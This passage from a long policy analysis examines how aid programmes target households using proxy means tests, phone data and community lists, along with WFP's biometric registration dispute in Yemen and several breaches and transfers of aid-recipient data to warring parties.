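Most of these tests use fresh survey data and household records, so they measure a model at its best. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, used a decade of repeated national surveys from four African countries to measure how quickly proxy means tests lose accuracy. Inclusion and exclusion errors started at an average of 42.4% and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically update their data every five to eight years, by which time errors would reach 51–56%.

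The paper separates two causes of declining accuracy. "Model decay" means the model's weights no longer fit, for instance because owning a phone has stopped being a sign of wealth. "Data decay" means the facts about the household have changed. Data decay reduced accuracy about three times as much as model decay. It is also harder to fix, because agencies can update the weights with a sample survey but have to revisit every family to update the facts. The paper recommends updating both every one to three years.

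Shelling or conscription can make a family's record badly outdated in a day, and new model weights won't help until somebody corrects the record. The 1.7-point figure is an average over whole countries, so it does not measure how much faster errors would grow in a district under attack.

Phone models can lose precision when the model or the phone records are out of date, even though phone companies' constant collection of new data should give these models an advantage. In Togo, using a model or records that were roughly 18 months old cut precision by 5–7 percentage points, nearly as much as the phone model had gained over selecting recipients by area. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so the older records contained nothing about them.

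*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) followed 505 phone users in Haiti from 2018 to 2021, a period of gang violence but not war. The correlation between the model's predictions and measured wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37, which the paper presents as decay. However, a model trained on the later data did even worse, at 0.32, so the older model's age cannot fully explain the drop. People were moving from ordinary calls to apps such as WhatsApp, which may have made wealth harder to infer from phone records by any method. The older model was also trained on the same 505 people, which may have helped it.

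The Haitian team matched 1,129 people to phone records in 2018 but could follow fewer than half of them to the end of the study, and wealthier people were more likely to remain. Displacement would make people even harder to follow, since families who flee often lose their phones or change their numbers.

### What the calmer settings leave untested

*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from the Togo results that phone data could support rapid targeting in crises. This conclusion is reasonable for a pandemic, in which most people stayed at home and phone towers kept working. War could make the model less accurate in ways that could not be observed in Togo.

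One problem is that these models can rely heavily on location. In Togo, a version of the model that used only the locations of people's calls had a correlation of 0.35 with the proxy means test, compared with 0.41 for the full model, so most of the full model's skill came from identifying poor areas. If a farmer loses everything and flees from a poor canton to the capital, the model could rate him as richer than before. If he stays and the local tower loses power, he may produce no phone records, and the Togo system could not score anyone without at least one outgoing call or text in the previous seven months.

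The models also seem better at detecting long-term poverty than sudden need. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tests on surveys from Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlations between predicted and measured household wealth ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, but food security was very difficult to predict. According to the World Bank, the method works best in varied populations, such as national samples that include both urban and rural households. People in a besieged town have often become poor recently and at the same time, so a phone model might rank them mainly by what they used to own.

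Satellite poverty maps have a similar weakness. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* explains that modellers learn how satellite images relate to wealth in surveyed places, then use that relationship to estimate wealth in places without surveys. The map of Togo relied on surveys from neighbouring countries, and its canton estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with average spending. In a war, an image may show an intact roof but not whether the owners have fled, and a blackout can make a rich district look poor.

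The Lebanese result is probably the most useful for humanitarian agencies, because it concerns refugees and is based on records agencies already hold. It should apply best to people who have reached a fairly stable country and least to those still moving.

### Applicants who learn the rule

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tests what happens when people have a reason to change the behaviour that a model observes. In a field experiment in Kenya, outside any war zone, the researchers built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, and they paid people according to the results. They compared standard machine learning with a method that accounts for how hard each behaviour is to fake.

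Suppose the number of calls predicts poverty slightly better than the number of places a person visits. A standard model would put most of its weight on calls, even though people can make fewer calls for a month much more easily than they can change where they work. The alternative method puts more weight on places. It is somewhat less accurate when people behave as usual, but it loses less accuracy when they change their behaviour in response to the rule. In the experiment, this method performed substantially better than standard machine learning.

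The Kenyan participants stood to gain a reward from an app. A hungry family has a stronger motive to game an aid system but may not know how it works. A complex rule offers some protection against gaming. According to the Togo study, a simple rule, such as paying the people who spend least on calls, would be easier to game if a government used it repeatedly. But applicants who cannot work out a rule also cannot check it for mistakes.

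People can also game the remedy that worked in Afghanistan, helping families without phones first, by hiding a phone to move up the list.

### Jordan's 57 indicators

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) examines a World Bank-financed cash programme for citizens of Jordan, which was not at war. The programme's algorithm uses 57 indicators, including household size and whether a family owns a car, livestock or a business (Toh and Braunschweiger 2023). According to AP (2023), Human Rights Watch found that the algorithm's ranking leaves out some people in need, such as owners of modest businesses.

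A formula that adds the same amount to a family's score for any business wrongly treats a shop with no customers like a thriving one.

Cases like these can reveal a badly chosen trait that an average error rate hides. They cannot show how common the mistake is, or whether another method would have left out fewer people. The Lebanese formula left out far fewer poor families than a lottery would have, but the owner of a failing shop who is wrongly excluded still needs someone with the authority to correct the score.

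### Community lists, whole areas and aid for all

A programme could also ask neighbours whom to help. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a phone-data model and a proxy means test in Bangladesh's Cox's Bazar district in 2023. The area hosts many Rohingya refugees but was not a war zone. The researchers measured the spending of 5,006 households and asked groups of 12–25 residents in each of 180 neighbourhoods to identify the poorest fifth. The proxy means test was the most accurate at identifying the households with the lowest spending, followed by the phone model and then the communities.

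This comparison favours the two models because they, unlike the communities, had been trained to predict spending. Residents, perhaps because they had a broader idea of need, were more likely to choose widows and widowers.

Communities may also be better at judging how a family will fare later. *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting* (Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere, 2020) found that a proxy means test in Burkina Faso was at first 14% more accurate than community selection, but that community selection later became more accurate. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) reports that community selection was more accurate after just one year, partly because communities had given more weight to traits that predicted future poverty. This could matter in a long war, where the money often arrives months after households are selected. But neighbours may know little about newly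 displaced families, and a local leader who answers to an armed group can influence who is selected.

Cost may determine the choice of method more often than accuracy does. The Afghan study estimates that screening a household costs about $2.20 with community selection, $4.00 with a proxy means test, and close to nothing with phone data. For 100,000 households, the proxy means test would cost $400,000, which is most of a $500,000 programme but less than 1% of a $50 million one. The Bangladesh study, which weighs such costs against accuracy, estimates that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. Phone data loses most of its cost advantage if staff have to meet people to ask permission to use their phone records.

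Helping every household in an area avoids the need to rank them. Where 80% of households are in need, this approach has an inclusion error of 20%, compared with 31% for the Lebanese formula, and leaves nobody out. These inclusion errors may do little harm, since 62% of the households in the Afghan villages that were not ultra-poor were still below the national poverty line.

The drawback is that each household gets less. The Togo team simulated a budget of $4 million for 154,238 people, which comes to $26 each if everyone gets a share, or about $89 each for the poorest 29%. To compare such options, they added up each person's welfare with a standard formula:

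U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ), with ρ = 3

Here y is what a person has before the payment and b is the payment. With ρ at 3, a small extra sum counts eight times as much for someone living on $1 a day as for someone living on $2. All the selection methods did better than equal shares if the government chose the right number of recipients. The calculation did not subtract the cost of selection.

Ranking would gain much less in a town where everyone lives on $0.90 to $1.00 a day. A small extra sum would count only 1.37 times as much for the poorest person as for the least poor, and the advantage would shrink as the payment grew. Equal shares would then be hard to beat, unless food was so scarce that an equal share could not keep anyone alive. The formula does not cover that case, because in it even a very small amount always helps.

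## Biometric registration observed in working aid programmes

Once an agency has chosen its households, it has to make sure the food reaches them. A paper list does little to ensure this in a war, because many people have no identity documents and whoever keeps the list can add names. Biometric registration links each name to a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. This can help confirm that the person collecting food is the person who enrolled, but it doesn't show whether that person needs food.

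Registration begins when a scanner takes an image of a finger, iris or face. The operator tries again if the image is too poor to use. Software turns the image into a template, a set of numbers that describes features such as the points where fingerprint ridges end or fork. It then compares the new template with all those already in the database, in a one-to-many search for people who have enrolled before. When a recipient comes for a ration, they show a card or give a number, and the software makes a one-to-one check of a new scan against the template stored under that number.

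People handle the cases that the software cannot settle. If the search at enrolment finds a possible duplicate, someone has to decide whether one person registered twice or the software matched two different people. If the check at collection fails, someone has to decide whether the person is an impostor or the registered recipient with, for example, a cut on her thumb.

### Rare errors in large databases

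A register of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. One million people make about 500 billion pairs, and a false match rate of one in a billion would produce about 500 false matches. In 2019 WFP planned to register 9 million people in northern Yemen, which would have made about 40 trillion pairs and, at the same rate, about 40,000 false matches.

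The check at collection involves only one comparison, so it can be much more lenient. With a false match rate of one in 10,000, someone using a stolen card would almost always fail. The same setting would be useless for the search at enrolment, where each newcomer to a database of a million people would match about 100 strangers.

Leniency at the counter matters because the other kind of error, failing to recognise the right person, affects far more people. If 2 million people collect food and the check fails for 1% of them, 20,000 genuine recipients are turned away. Over 12 monthly distributions, the same reported failure rate could mean that about 227,000 people miss at least one ration, if failures are random each month, or that 20,000 people get nothing all year, if the same people fail every time.

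Missing a ration also does more harm when distributions are rare. WFP's general food programme in Yemen went from 12 distribution rounds in 2021 to four in 2024, according to WFP's *Corporate Emergency Evaluation of the World Food Programme's Response in Yemen*. A family turned away once in 2024 would have lost a quarter of its food aid for the year.

Yemen also provides a rare count of possible duplicates from a working system. Internal auditors at WFP (2025) found 55,035 duplicate biometric records in the agency's Aden office, in the south, all awaiting review. They were 5% of the records, which implies a database of about 1.1 million. At a false match rate of one in a billion comparisons, chance would account for only about 600 matches, and nearly all the duplicates would be real. At one in 10 million, chance would produce about 60,000 matches, more than the auditors counted. The 5% figure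 is therefore hard to interpret without the system's false match rate in Yemeni conditions, and an agency that removed all 55,035 records without a review could cut off people who had done nothing wrong.

### Who gets left out

Scanner failures are likely to be more common in some groups than in others. Years of farm or building work can wear down the ridges of a fingerprint, and prints often become harder to read with age. Young children have small prints that change as they grow. Cataracts or eye injuries can spoil an iris scan, and some people have no hands to scan. If 200,000 of the 2 million recipients are older manual workers with a failure rate of 5.5%, and the rate for everyone else is 0.5%, the average is still 1%, but the older manual workers account for more than half of the failures despite being a tenth of the recipients.

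A fallback procedure can prevent most of this harm. Staff can try another finger, check an identity document, accept a relative whom the household has named in advance, or ask a supervisor to override the result. A dishonest official could use any of these fallbacks to let an impostor through, so the agency needs to record each use. If staff at most counters override 1% of checks and staff at one counter override 30%, the agency should visit that counter. The cause may be fraud, a broken scanner, or manual work such as stonemasonry that has worn down many residents' fingerprints.

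Registration can also exclude people before they reach the scanner. In the areas held by Yemen's internationally recognised government, WFP required every member of a household to attend, with exemptions for groups such as infants, elderly people and people with disabilities. In the north, where a woman may not be able to travel without a male guardian, the WFP evaluation warned that households headed by women might be unable to reach the registration site. The northern exercise recorded names and documents but no biometrics, so this risk did not come from scanning.

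Complaints are an unreliable measure of such exclusion. Auditors at WFP (2022) noted that people who could not read, had a disability or lacked a phone might need other ways to reach the agency. They also found that when people who were not on the list called the hotline, operators explained that WFP used standard criteria and then closed the calls.

Giving biometric data is officially voluntary in Yemen, but PRIO reports that critics question whether consent means much when people must accept registration to get life-saving food. A real choice would require another way to collect the same ration. WFP had one in 2024, when it held biometrics for 58% of the 1.8 million people with cards for its digital system and identified the rest by biographic data such as names and document numbers. But it used biographic data because registration was incomplete, which does not mean that anyone could choose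 this option.

### Yemen's dispute over fingerprints and food

The Houthis, an armed movement also known as Ansar Allah, took Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014. A Saudi-led coalition entered the war the following year on the side of the internationally recognised government. The Houthis have since governed most of the north, where most of Yemen's hungry people live, so WFP has had to negotiate access with a warring party.

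In 2018, reports of aid food on sale in Sana'a prompted WFP to check what its recipients were getting. Monitors photographed trucks illicitly removing food from distribution centres. They also found that local officials were manipulating the selection of recipients and that distribution records were false. At least one of WFP's local partners, an organisation affiliated with the Houthi-run education ministry, was involved. WFP (2019) estimated in slides for its executive board that 1,200 tonnes of food might have gone astray from seven centres in August and September 2018. Sixty percent of the intended recipients there who answered WFP's questions had not received their food.

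WFP demanded biometric registration across Yemen, and at first the Houthis seemed to agree. The authorities in Sana'a signed a concept note in January 2019 but raised objections in April, according to WFP (2019). Reuters' *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (2019) cites sources who said Houthi leaders asked the agency to stop registering people after realising that the system would bypass their supervision.

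WFP argued that it needed a way to verify independently that food was reaching hungry people. The local partner implicated in the diversion had ties to the Houthi authorities, so if those authorities had run the register, they would have been checking themselves. Many Yemenis also had no identity documents, and paper ones are easier to steal or alter. The National's *WFP Yemen's new chapter as Houthis accept aid safeguards* reports that David Beasley, then head of WFP, later told the UN Security Council that biometrics in Houthi areas would give donors the confidence to provide new money.

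The Houthis said that WFP's insistence on controlling the data broke Yemeni law, and that the Social Welfare Fund, an agency based in Sana'a, should run the process. Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, a senior leader, told Reuters that WFP had refused alternatives his side offered, such as giving recipients cards and replacing food with cash. He called for an independent investigation because WFP took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were leading the war against his movement. WFP replied that its funding did not affect its independence.

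The Houthis also alleged that WFP could be a front for intelligence work. In *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen*, Clausen and Martins (2021) consider that WFP's partnership with data analytics company Palantir gave this allegation some credence. They warn that a leak or theft of personal data in Yemen could be a matter of life and death, but add that effective food distribution is as well.

Both sides had reasonable arguments and their own interests. An authority accused of diverting food had a motive to resist a register it could not edit. But even if no food had gone missing, a warring party would also have reason to worry about a foreign-funded body holding the fingerprints of millions of people in its territory. WFP's case for independent checks was stronger than its case for biometrics, because it had uncovered the 2018 diversion through monitors and interviews.

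In June 2019 WFP suspended food aid in Sana'a city, affecting 850,000 people. WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen* called this a last resort and said that nutrition programmes for malnourished children, pregnant women and nursing mothers would continue. Elizabeth Dickinson of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*, said civilians had been "on the losing end" before and after the decision.

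The two sides signed an agreement on 3 August. WFP's *World Food Programme welcomes progress on key accountability measures* (2019) announced that distributions would resume after the Eid al-Adha holiday, two months after they had stopped, and that WFP would start registering 9 million people in Houthi areas. Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen* reported that the system there was still not running in February 2020, and that a Houthi official was again calling WFP's demand for control of the data illegal.

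Under the storage compromise that followed, registration devices would stay off the internet and WFP would keep the data in a secure joint server room inside Yemen, according to Biometric Update's *Report weights transparency and privacy of biometrics for Yemen humanitarian aid*. This addressed part of the Houthi objection, because the data would not leave the country. Whether the arrangement protects the people in the database depends on who can open the files and what happens if one side leaves.

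Beasley had announced a pilot for 150,000 people. WFP completed it in June 2021 with about 60,000. WFP then hoped to register 9.6 million people in the north, but the Houthis had not approved the plan when auditors visited in May 2022.

By then the internationally recognised government, the other side in the war, had also stopped registration. In December 2021 it told local authorities not to let any organisation collect biometrics. WFP had registered 2.3 million of the 13 million people it wanted to cover (18%), mainly in the south. The order makes it harder to explain resistance to biometrics purely as a Houthi attempt to protect stolen food.

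### From stalled registration to withdrawal

WFP continued to feed millions of people in the north without a working biometric system. Staff checked spreadsheets for repeated entries within each partner's list and between partners in the same governorate (province). Nobody compared lists across governorates, so a family registered in two could go unnoticed. In 2021 WFP also made 272,000 phone calls to ask recipients whether their food had arrived.

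In late 2023 WFP paused general food aid for 9.5 million people in northern Yemen, a far larger interruption than the 2019 suspension. Biometrics alone do not explain the pause, which resulted from a lack of money and a long dispute over outdated recipient lists. In December WFP and the Houthis agreed to cut the number of recipients to 6.5 million. In 2024 they tested a new registration in three districts using national identity documents, because the Houthis would not allow biometrics.

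Severe food deprivation increased during the pause. The evaluation summary that WFP gave its board (WFP, 2025) concluded that the agency could have done more to limit the harm, and that the pause had damaged perceptions of WFP's neutrality and independence, which the agency had been trying to protect.

WFP considered the three-district test a success and planned to extend it. But the Houthis detained UN staff in June 2024 and again in January 2025, and a WFP employee died in detention in February 2025. These events, along with an American stop order and a funding shortage, stopped the extension.

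WFP suspended its work in Houthi areas in late August 2025, after further raids in which the Houthis detained 38 of its employees. In January 2026 it decided to end the contracts of all 365 staff there, according to L'Orient Today's *WFP terminates all staff contracts in Yemen* (2026). DW reports that the Houthis have claimed UN staff are foreign spies but have offered no evidence. According to a situation report by WFP (2026) from the spring, all UN activities in Houthi areas were still suspended and 38 WFP employees remained in detention. WFP no longer has anyone working in the north, so it cannot exercise joint control of biometric data there.

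Fighting then escalated, and by 21 September 2026 the Houthis had seized Yemen's Red Sea coast and more than 120,000 people had fled their homes within the country (Slodkowski, 2026, *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate*). WFP expanded its emergency aid in Taiz, Aden and Lahj (WFP, *World Food Programme Scales Up Food Assistance as Displacement and Hunger Rise*).

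One of the better arguments for biometrics is their usefulness during mass flight. Clausen and Martins note that agencies can adjust their services more quickly when registered families have to move, and a woman who loses her papers on the road still has her fingerprints. But biometrics can identify only people who have enrolled. By 2024, WFP had biometrics for only about 1 million of the 4.5 million people receiving its general food aid in Yemen.

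### Which kinds of diversion biometrics can stop

Food can go missing at many points, and biometric checks cover only some of them.

| How food goes missing | What a biometric system can do |
|---|---|
| One person registers twice | Detect it, if the search covers every list |
| An official adds invented people | Make it much harder, because each entry needs a real body |
| An official enrols friends who are not in need | Nothing, because their fingerprints are genuine |
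| Staff record handouts that never happened | Make it harder, if every handout requires a live scan |
| Staff give a recipient less than the full ration | Nothing, because the scan still matches |
| Someone takes food before it is distributed | Reveal a shortfall if rations delivered exceed scans, but not prevent the theft |
| Armed men take food from families afterwards | Nothing |

Most of these rows apply to Yemen. Live scans would have made it harder to falsify distribution records in Sana'a. They would not have corrected the manipulated selection of recipients, and they could have exposed the removal of food by truck only if someone independent had compared scans with deliveries. In Sa'ada, in the far north, a scanner would have recorded each recipient as fed, even though recipients were getting only a third of their intended ration.

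The 1,200 tonnes also do not show how much aid was diverted in total, because they came from seven centres that monitors had identified as a problem, and WFP monitored only a third of its distribution points in 2018. No registration system could have released the 51,000 tonnes of UN wheat, more than 40 times as much, that had been stuck in the port of Hodeidah since September that year and were at risk of rotting.

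Transport was still a weak point in 2021, when 537,000 tonnes of food, half of all that WFP moved in Yemen, went straight from ports and mills to distribution points without passing through the warehouses WFP had set up as checkpoints. WFP's auditors warned that this could increase the risk of loss or substitution. WFP had also stopped monitoring markets for its own food, although reports of food on sale had led to the discovery in 2018.

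Biometrics also do not update a list that has the wrong people on it. WFP's general food lists in Yemen dated from 2018, and newly displaced families often received only a single emergency ration. In Al Makha district, local officials told evaluators that the number of displaced people needing food had doubled to 200,000 since 2019, while WFP was helping about 50,000 people. Even if a scanner identified all 50,000 correctly, most of the displaced would still lack regular food aid.

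### Why fewer names do not prove less fraud

When agencies introduce biometrics, their lists may shrink, but the drop doesn't measure how much fraud they prevented. Suppose a district has 100,000 names on its old list and 85,000 people enrol. The missing 15,000 names could be invented, or they could belong to people who had died, moved away, feared giving their fingerprints or could not reach the site. To find out, the agency has to look for a sample of the missing people, which is expensive and often dangerous in a war.

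The planned reduction from 9.5 million to 6.5 million recipients in northern Yemen is an especially poor measure of fraud, because the two sides agreed on it before the new registration began. The 55,035 duplicates in Aden, even if all were real, would not measure stolen food either. Some people may have enrolled again after losing a card, and a second record causes a loss only if somebody uses it to collect a second ration.

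WFP's audits provide evidence about whether controls exist and whether staff use them. They also describe biometric registration as key to reducing fraud and diversion. That is a reasonable expectation for duplicate registrations, but an audit that finds a control missing does not measure how much food the control would save.

A before-and-after comparison can also credit biometric registration with improvements that had other causes. After 2018, WFP set up warehouse checkpoints and improved its complaints system while expanding biometric registration. Suppose surveys find that the share of listed families receiving their full ration rose from 70% to 85% in districts with scanners, and from 70% to 80% in similar districts without them. The scanners would then account for at most 5 points of the 15-point rise, and the other controls or a change in the war would account for the rest.

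Southern Yemen had far more biometric registration than the north, but it is not a suitable comparison group because the two regions had different authorities, currency values and, in some years, rations. A fairer test would introduce scanners in randomly chosen districts first and use the same independent monitoring everywhere. Interviewers would also need to visit families who received nothing, or the study could count a wrongly excluded family as a saving.

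Choosing at random which districts get scanners first need not delay food for anyone, because the districts still waiting could keep their existing system. Some would have to wait in any case, since an agency can register only a limited number of districts at a time. In Yemen, however, the warring parties decided where WFP could use scanners, and a party with something to hide would be the least likely to agree to random selection.

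### Kenyan citizens in a refugee database

A biometric match can be technically correct and still lead to a harmful decision. In north-eastern Kenya, some citizens, many of them ethnic Somalis, registered as refugees to get food and services available in the camps. Some were children when their families enrolled them. Years later, they applied for the national identity cards that Kenyans need for formal work, voting and much else in adult life. Officials found their fingerprints in refugee records and refused to issue the cards.

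The mistake was to treat a refugee record as proof that someone was not Kenyan. A stricter match threshold would not have helped, because the software had found the right people. To correct the mistake, an official needs other evidence of citizenship, such as a parent's identity card, and the authority to accept it and cancel the old record.

Under the aid programme's rules, these families were inclusion errors because they were not refugees, although many were hungry. An evaluation of the food distributions might have counted the discovery of their double registration as a success, but it would not have recorded the harm, which came years later in a different government office.

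## Case reports of aid data reaching warring parties

The Kenyan families got into difficulty when officials who issue identity cards searched a database of refugee fingerprints. In a war, the people searching aid records may belong to an army or an armed group. Case reports vary widely in what they establish, and a four-step scale makes them easier to compare. The lowest step, "exposed", means that someone without permission could read the data. "Obtained" means that a warring party holds a copy. "Used" means that the party consulted the records to decide something about a person. "Traced harm" requires evidence that the decision harmed someone, for example through an arrest that would not have happened without the record.

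The scale measures evidence rather than danger. An intelligence service that copies a database has good reason to keep quiet about it, so a case may stay at "exposed" for years while somebody uses the records. Some cases also skip the lowest step, as when a government at war orders an agency to hand over a list and so has the data from the start without a break-in.

| Case | Route | Whose data | Highest step that public evidence supports |
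|---|---|---|---|
| WFP in Gaza, 2026 | Theft | People registering for aid | Exposed |
| ICRC, 2022 | Theft | Missing people, separated families, detainees | Exposed |
| UNHCR health system, 2026 | Theft | Refugees and others in 11 countries | Exposed |
| Rohingya in Bangladesh, from 2018 | Sharing by the host state | Refugees | Used, to decide who could return |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | Capture of equipment | Mostly soldiers, police and officials | Traced harm for state employment records; none shown for aid data |
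| Israel's registration rules, 2025–26 | Legal compulsion | Aid workers | Probably obtained, from groups that complied |
| Food sites in Gaza, 2025 | Surveillance at distribution points | People collecting food | Use reported by a contractor; operators deny gathering intelligence |
| Hospitals in Syria, 2019 | Notification by aid groups | Locations of buildings | Obtained; use not shown |

How aid data reaches a warring party matters because a defence against one route may not work against another. Encryption can stop a thief who copies a server from reading the data, but it can't protect the data from a ministry that can order the agency to decrypt it.

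### The Gaza registration breach

Palestinians in Gaza can register for food and cash from WFP through an application called People Portal, and more than 2 million people have entered their details. An intruder gained access to the system on 14 May 2026. WFP confirmed the breach to Goldberg and Loy of the news outlet The New Humanitarian on 2 June, and said it had exposed personal information from about 600,000 households.

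The breach exposed names, identity numbers, mobile numbers and location data. Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* reports that the location data included the neighbourhood people gave when they registered. In *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh asked WFP to clarify what else "location data" covered. Map coordinates, if they were included, could identify a single tent in a neighbourhood that may hold thousands of people.

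The number of households seems high. Even if the breach covered all 2 million people who had registered, 600,000 households would average 3.3 people each, and households in Gaza averaged more than five before the war. WFP may be counting registrations, including those of families that the fighting has split up.

WFP has confirmed the date of the intrusion but told Goldberg and Loy that it could not answer other questions about the timeline. The rest comes from an anonymous whistleblower. By this account, an "independent expert" used WFP's feedback channel for aid recipients to warn of weaknesses in the application two days before the breach. The Palestine office passed the warning to headquarters in Rome, where the cybersecurity team assured staff that it had resolved the problem. The intruder got in that same day, and WFP noticed a day or two later. (7amleh attributes the warning to WFP's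 own staff, but the whistleblower describes them only as relaying it.)

If the whistleblower is right, WFP had a chance to prevent the breach. But WFP has not disclosed how the attack worked, and the whistleblower's account does not show that the intruder used the weakness the expert had reported. The repair may have been incomplete, or there may have been another way in.

WFP told people in Gaza about the intrusion in a Telegram message on 31 May, 17 days after it happened. 7amleh contrasts this with a 72-hour benchmark for reporting breaches. That figure is best known from European data protection law, which sets a 72-hour deadline for telling the regulator and requires that the people affected be told "without undue delay" if the risk to them is high. Waiting more than two weeks after detection is hard to defend by either standard. The whistleblower said that WFP had still not assessed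 the risks to people in Gaza when it sent the message.

WFP's messages said that aid would continue as normal and that nobody needed to register again. They also told recipients to be wary of anyone who claimed to represent WFP and asked for information or money. This advice is sensible against fraud but offers little protection from an army. Aaron Martin, who teaches data science at the University of Virginia, told Goldberg and Loy it was unclear what people were supposed to do with the news "besides freak out". A family can change its phone number if it can find a SIM card, but it can't change its identity number and may have nowhere else to pitch its tent.

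WFP said that it had shut down the platform, contained the intrusion and strengthened its security, and that the breach had not touched SCOPE, its global registration database. *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (Fatafta, Coppi and Khan, 2026), a joint statement by civil society groups, said in mid-June that the full extent of the breach was still unknown. No one has claimed responsibility, and no public account since then has identified the intruder. WFP's work with Palantir and a critical audit in 2022 had already drawn attention to how it handles data.

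Public evidence shows only that the data was exposed, not who obtained it. Suspicion has naturally fallen on the warring parties, but criminals also buy lists of phone numbers, and desperate people who are expecting a message about food are vulnerable to fraud.

How much a warring party would gain from the file depends on the data it already holds. Israel controls the Palestinian population registry, so it would learn little from names and identity numbers. Current phone numbers and neighbourhoods would be more useful, because the war has displaced most of Gaza's people, often several times. A local militia with no registry of its own would learn much more.

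Harm from this breach would also be unusually difficult to trace. Nearly everyone in Gaza has registered with WFP, so there may be hardly any similar people outside the file with whom an investigator could compare rates of arrest or killing.

### Break-ins at other agencies

Goldberg and Loy wrote at the time that the Gaza breach may have been the largest known exposure of aid recipients' data. They compared it with a January 2022 attack on the ICRC, which compromised the records of more than 515,000 people, according to SecurityWeek. The ICRC helps families find relatives lost through war, migration or disaster, and the records covered missing people, separated families and detainees.

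The ICRC published a fuller account of the breach in February 2022. The intruders had entered on 9 November 2021 through a known flaw in a password-management program that the ICRC had not yet patched, and stayed for 70 days. They used code written specifically for the ICRC's servers, which suggests a skilled group that targeted the ICRC deliberately. The ICRC said it had to presume that the intruders had copied the data, but it had received no ransom demand and found no sign that anyone had published or sold the records. It did not say who was responsible.

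The attacker made no ransom demand, which makes ordinary crime less likely, and some governments would want a list of missing people and the relatives looking for them. Some of those people are missing because they are hiding from one side in a war. A state is therefore a plausible suspect, but the evidence doesn't show which state, or whether it was at war. Because the attacker hasn't been identified, this case also stays at "exposed".

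In December 2026 UNHCR announced that intruders had exploited a vulnerability in a system its staff use to monitor refugees' health and nutrition. Greig (2026) reports in *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach* that the attack affected 660,000 people in at least 11 countries, including South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Burkina Faso, which all have armed conflicts. The exposed data included health information for 140,000 of them. UNHCR does not know who carried out the attack and has not said when it took place.

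Health records may do more harm per person than a ration list, a difference that a count of the people affected doesn't show. A note about a gunshot wound could make a young man a suspect at a checkpoint, although UNHCR has not said whether the records contain such detail.

The Norwegian Refugee Council reported a 2023 attack on a database with information about thousands of people in one country. In April 2026 it announced another possible security problem but had no confirmation that any data was affected, so this case falls below the lowest step of the scale (Norwegian Refugee Council, 2026).

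### Rohingya records sent to Myanmar

More than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh in 2017 when Myanmar's army attacked their villages. From 2018 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered the refugees, took their biometrics and issued the cards they needed for aid. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 refugees, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide whom to let back in. Myanmar had cleared about 42,000 of them, or 5%, to return.

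A government hosting refugees passed their data to the state whose army had driven them out. There was no break-in, and the recipient is known. That state used the data, so the case reaches "used", further than any of the thefts.

The dispute is about whether the refugees consented to having their data shared. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and nearly all said that staff had told them to register for aid without mentioning that their data could go to Myanmar. Staff gave them a receipt with a box recording their answer on data sharing, but the receipt was in English, which few of them could read. Some went into hiding in other camps after learning that Myanmar had cleared them for return, because they feared being sent back.

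UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said that staff had asked each family separately and expressly whether Bangladesh could share the family's data with Myanmar, and that families would receive aid whatever they answered. The sharing was meant to help refugees establish their right to return, which mattered because Myanmar had long refused most Rohingya citizenship and could otherwise deny that they had ever lived there.

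Both accounts may be partly true. Even if staff ask a separate question about Myanmar, a father who has just been told that registration brings food may say yes to everything on the form. Human Rights Watch did not choose its 24 interviewees at random, so the interviews can't be used to estimate what share of the 830,000 misunderstood. They do show that the procedure failed for some people, and UNHCR could have estimated how many by asking a random sample what they thought they had agreed to.

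Myanmar's use of the data led directly to a family going into hiding out of fear, which is itself a harm. The public record does not connect any arrest, attack or forced return to the files. But Myanmar still has whatever data it received, and a refugee who withdraws consent in Bangladesh cannot make it delete its copy.

### Equipment left to the Taliban

When Kabul fell in August 2021, The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized US military devices for scanning irises, fingerprints and faces. The US military had used these handheld scanners to look for insurgents and to identify Afghans who worked with coalition forces. MIT Technology Review described a second danger in the payroll system of the Afghan army and police, which held about half a million records with details of each member's career and family.

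These were mainly state and military systems, although people often cite this case as a warning about humanitarian biometrics. Aid agencies had also collected biometrics from Afghans, including UNHCR, which began scanning the irises of refugees returning from Pakistan in 2002. The public reports on the captured equipment do not show that the Taliban obtained those scans.

A captured scanner is less useful than a captured database because it may hold only some of the records, and the people who seized it may lack the passwords or the connection to the central server. Still, a Taliban commander said in 2021 that his unit was using scanners to check people against the former government's records, and Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the Taliban had scanned a former military commander in detention.

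The strongest evidence of harm concerns ordinary employment records. In November 2021 Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of more than 100 former members of the security forces. It reported that the Taliban had used employment records left behind by the government to identify people for arrest and execution. This is the most severe kind of harm, and it required no biometric data, because a name, rank and home village can be enough to identify someone.

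Aid agencies keep lists with similar details, and they too sometimes have to leave in a hurry, as WFP recently did in northern Yemen. The storage compromise there called for a jointly controlled server room, but whoever takes over an office does not need to honour data agreements its former occupants signed.

### Staff lists as a condition of access

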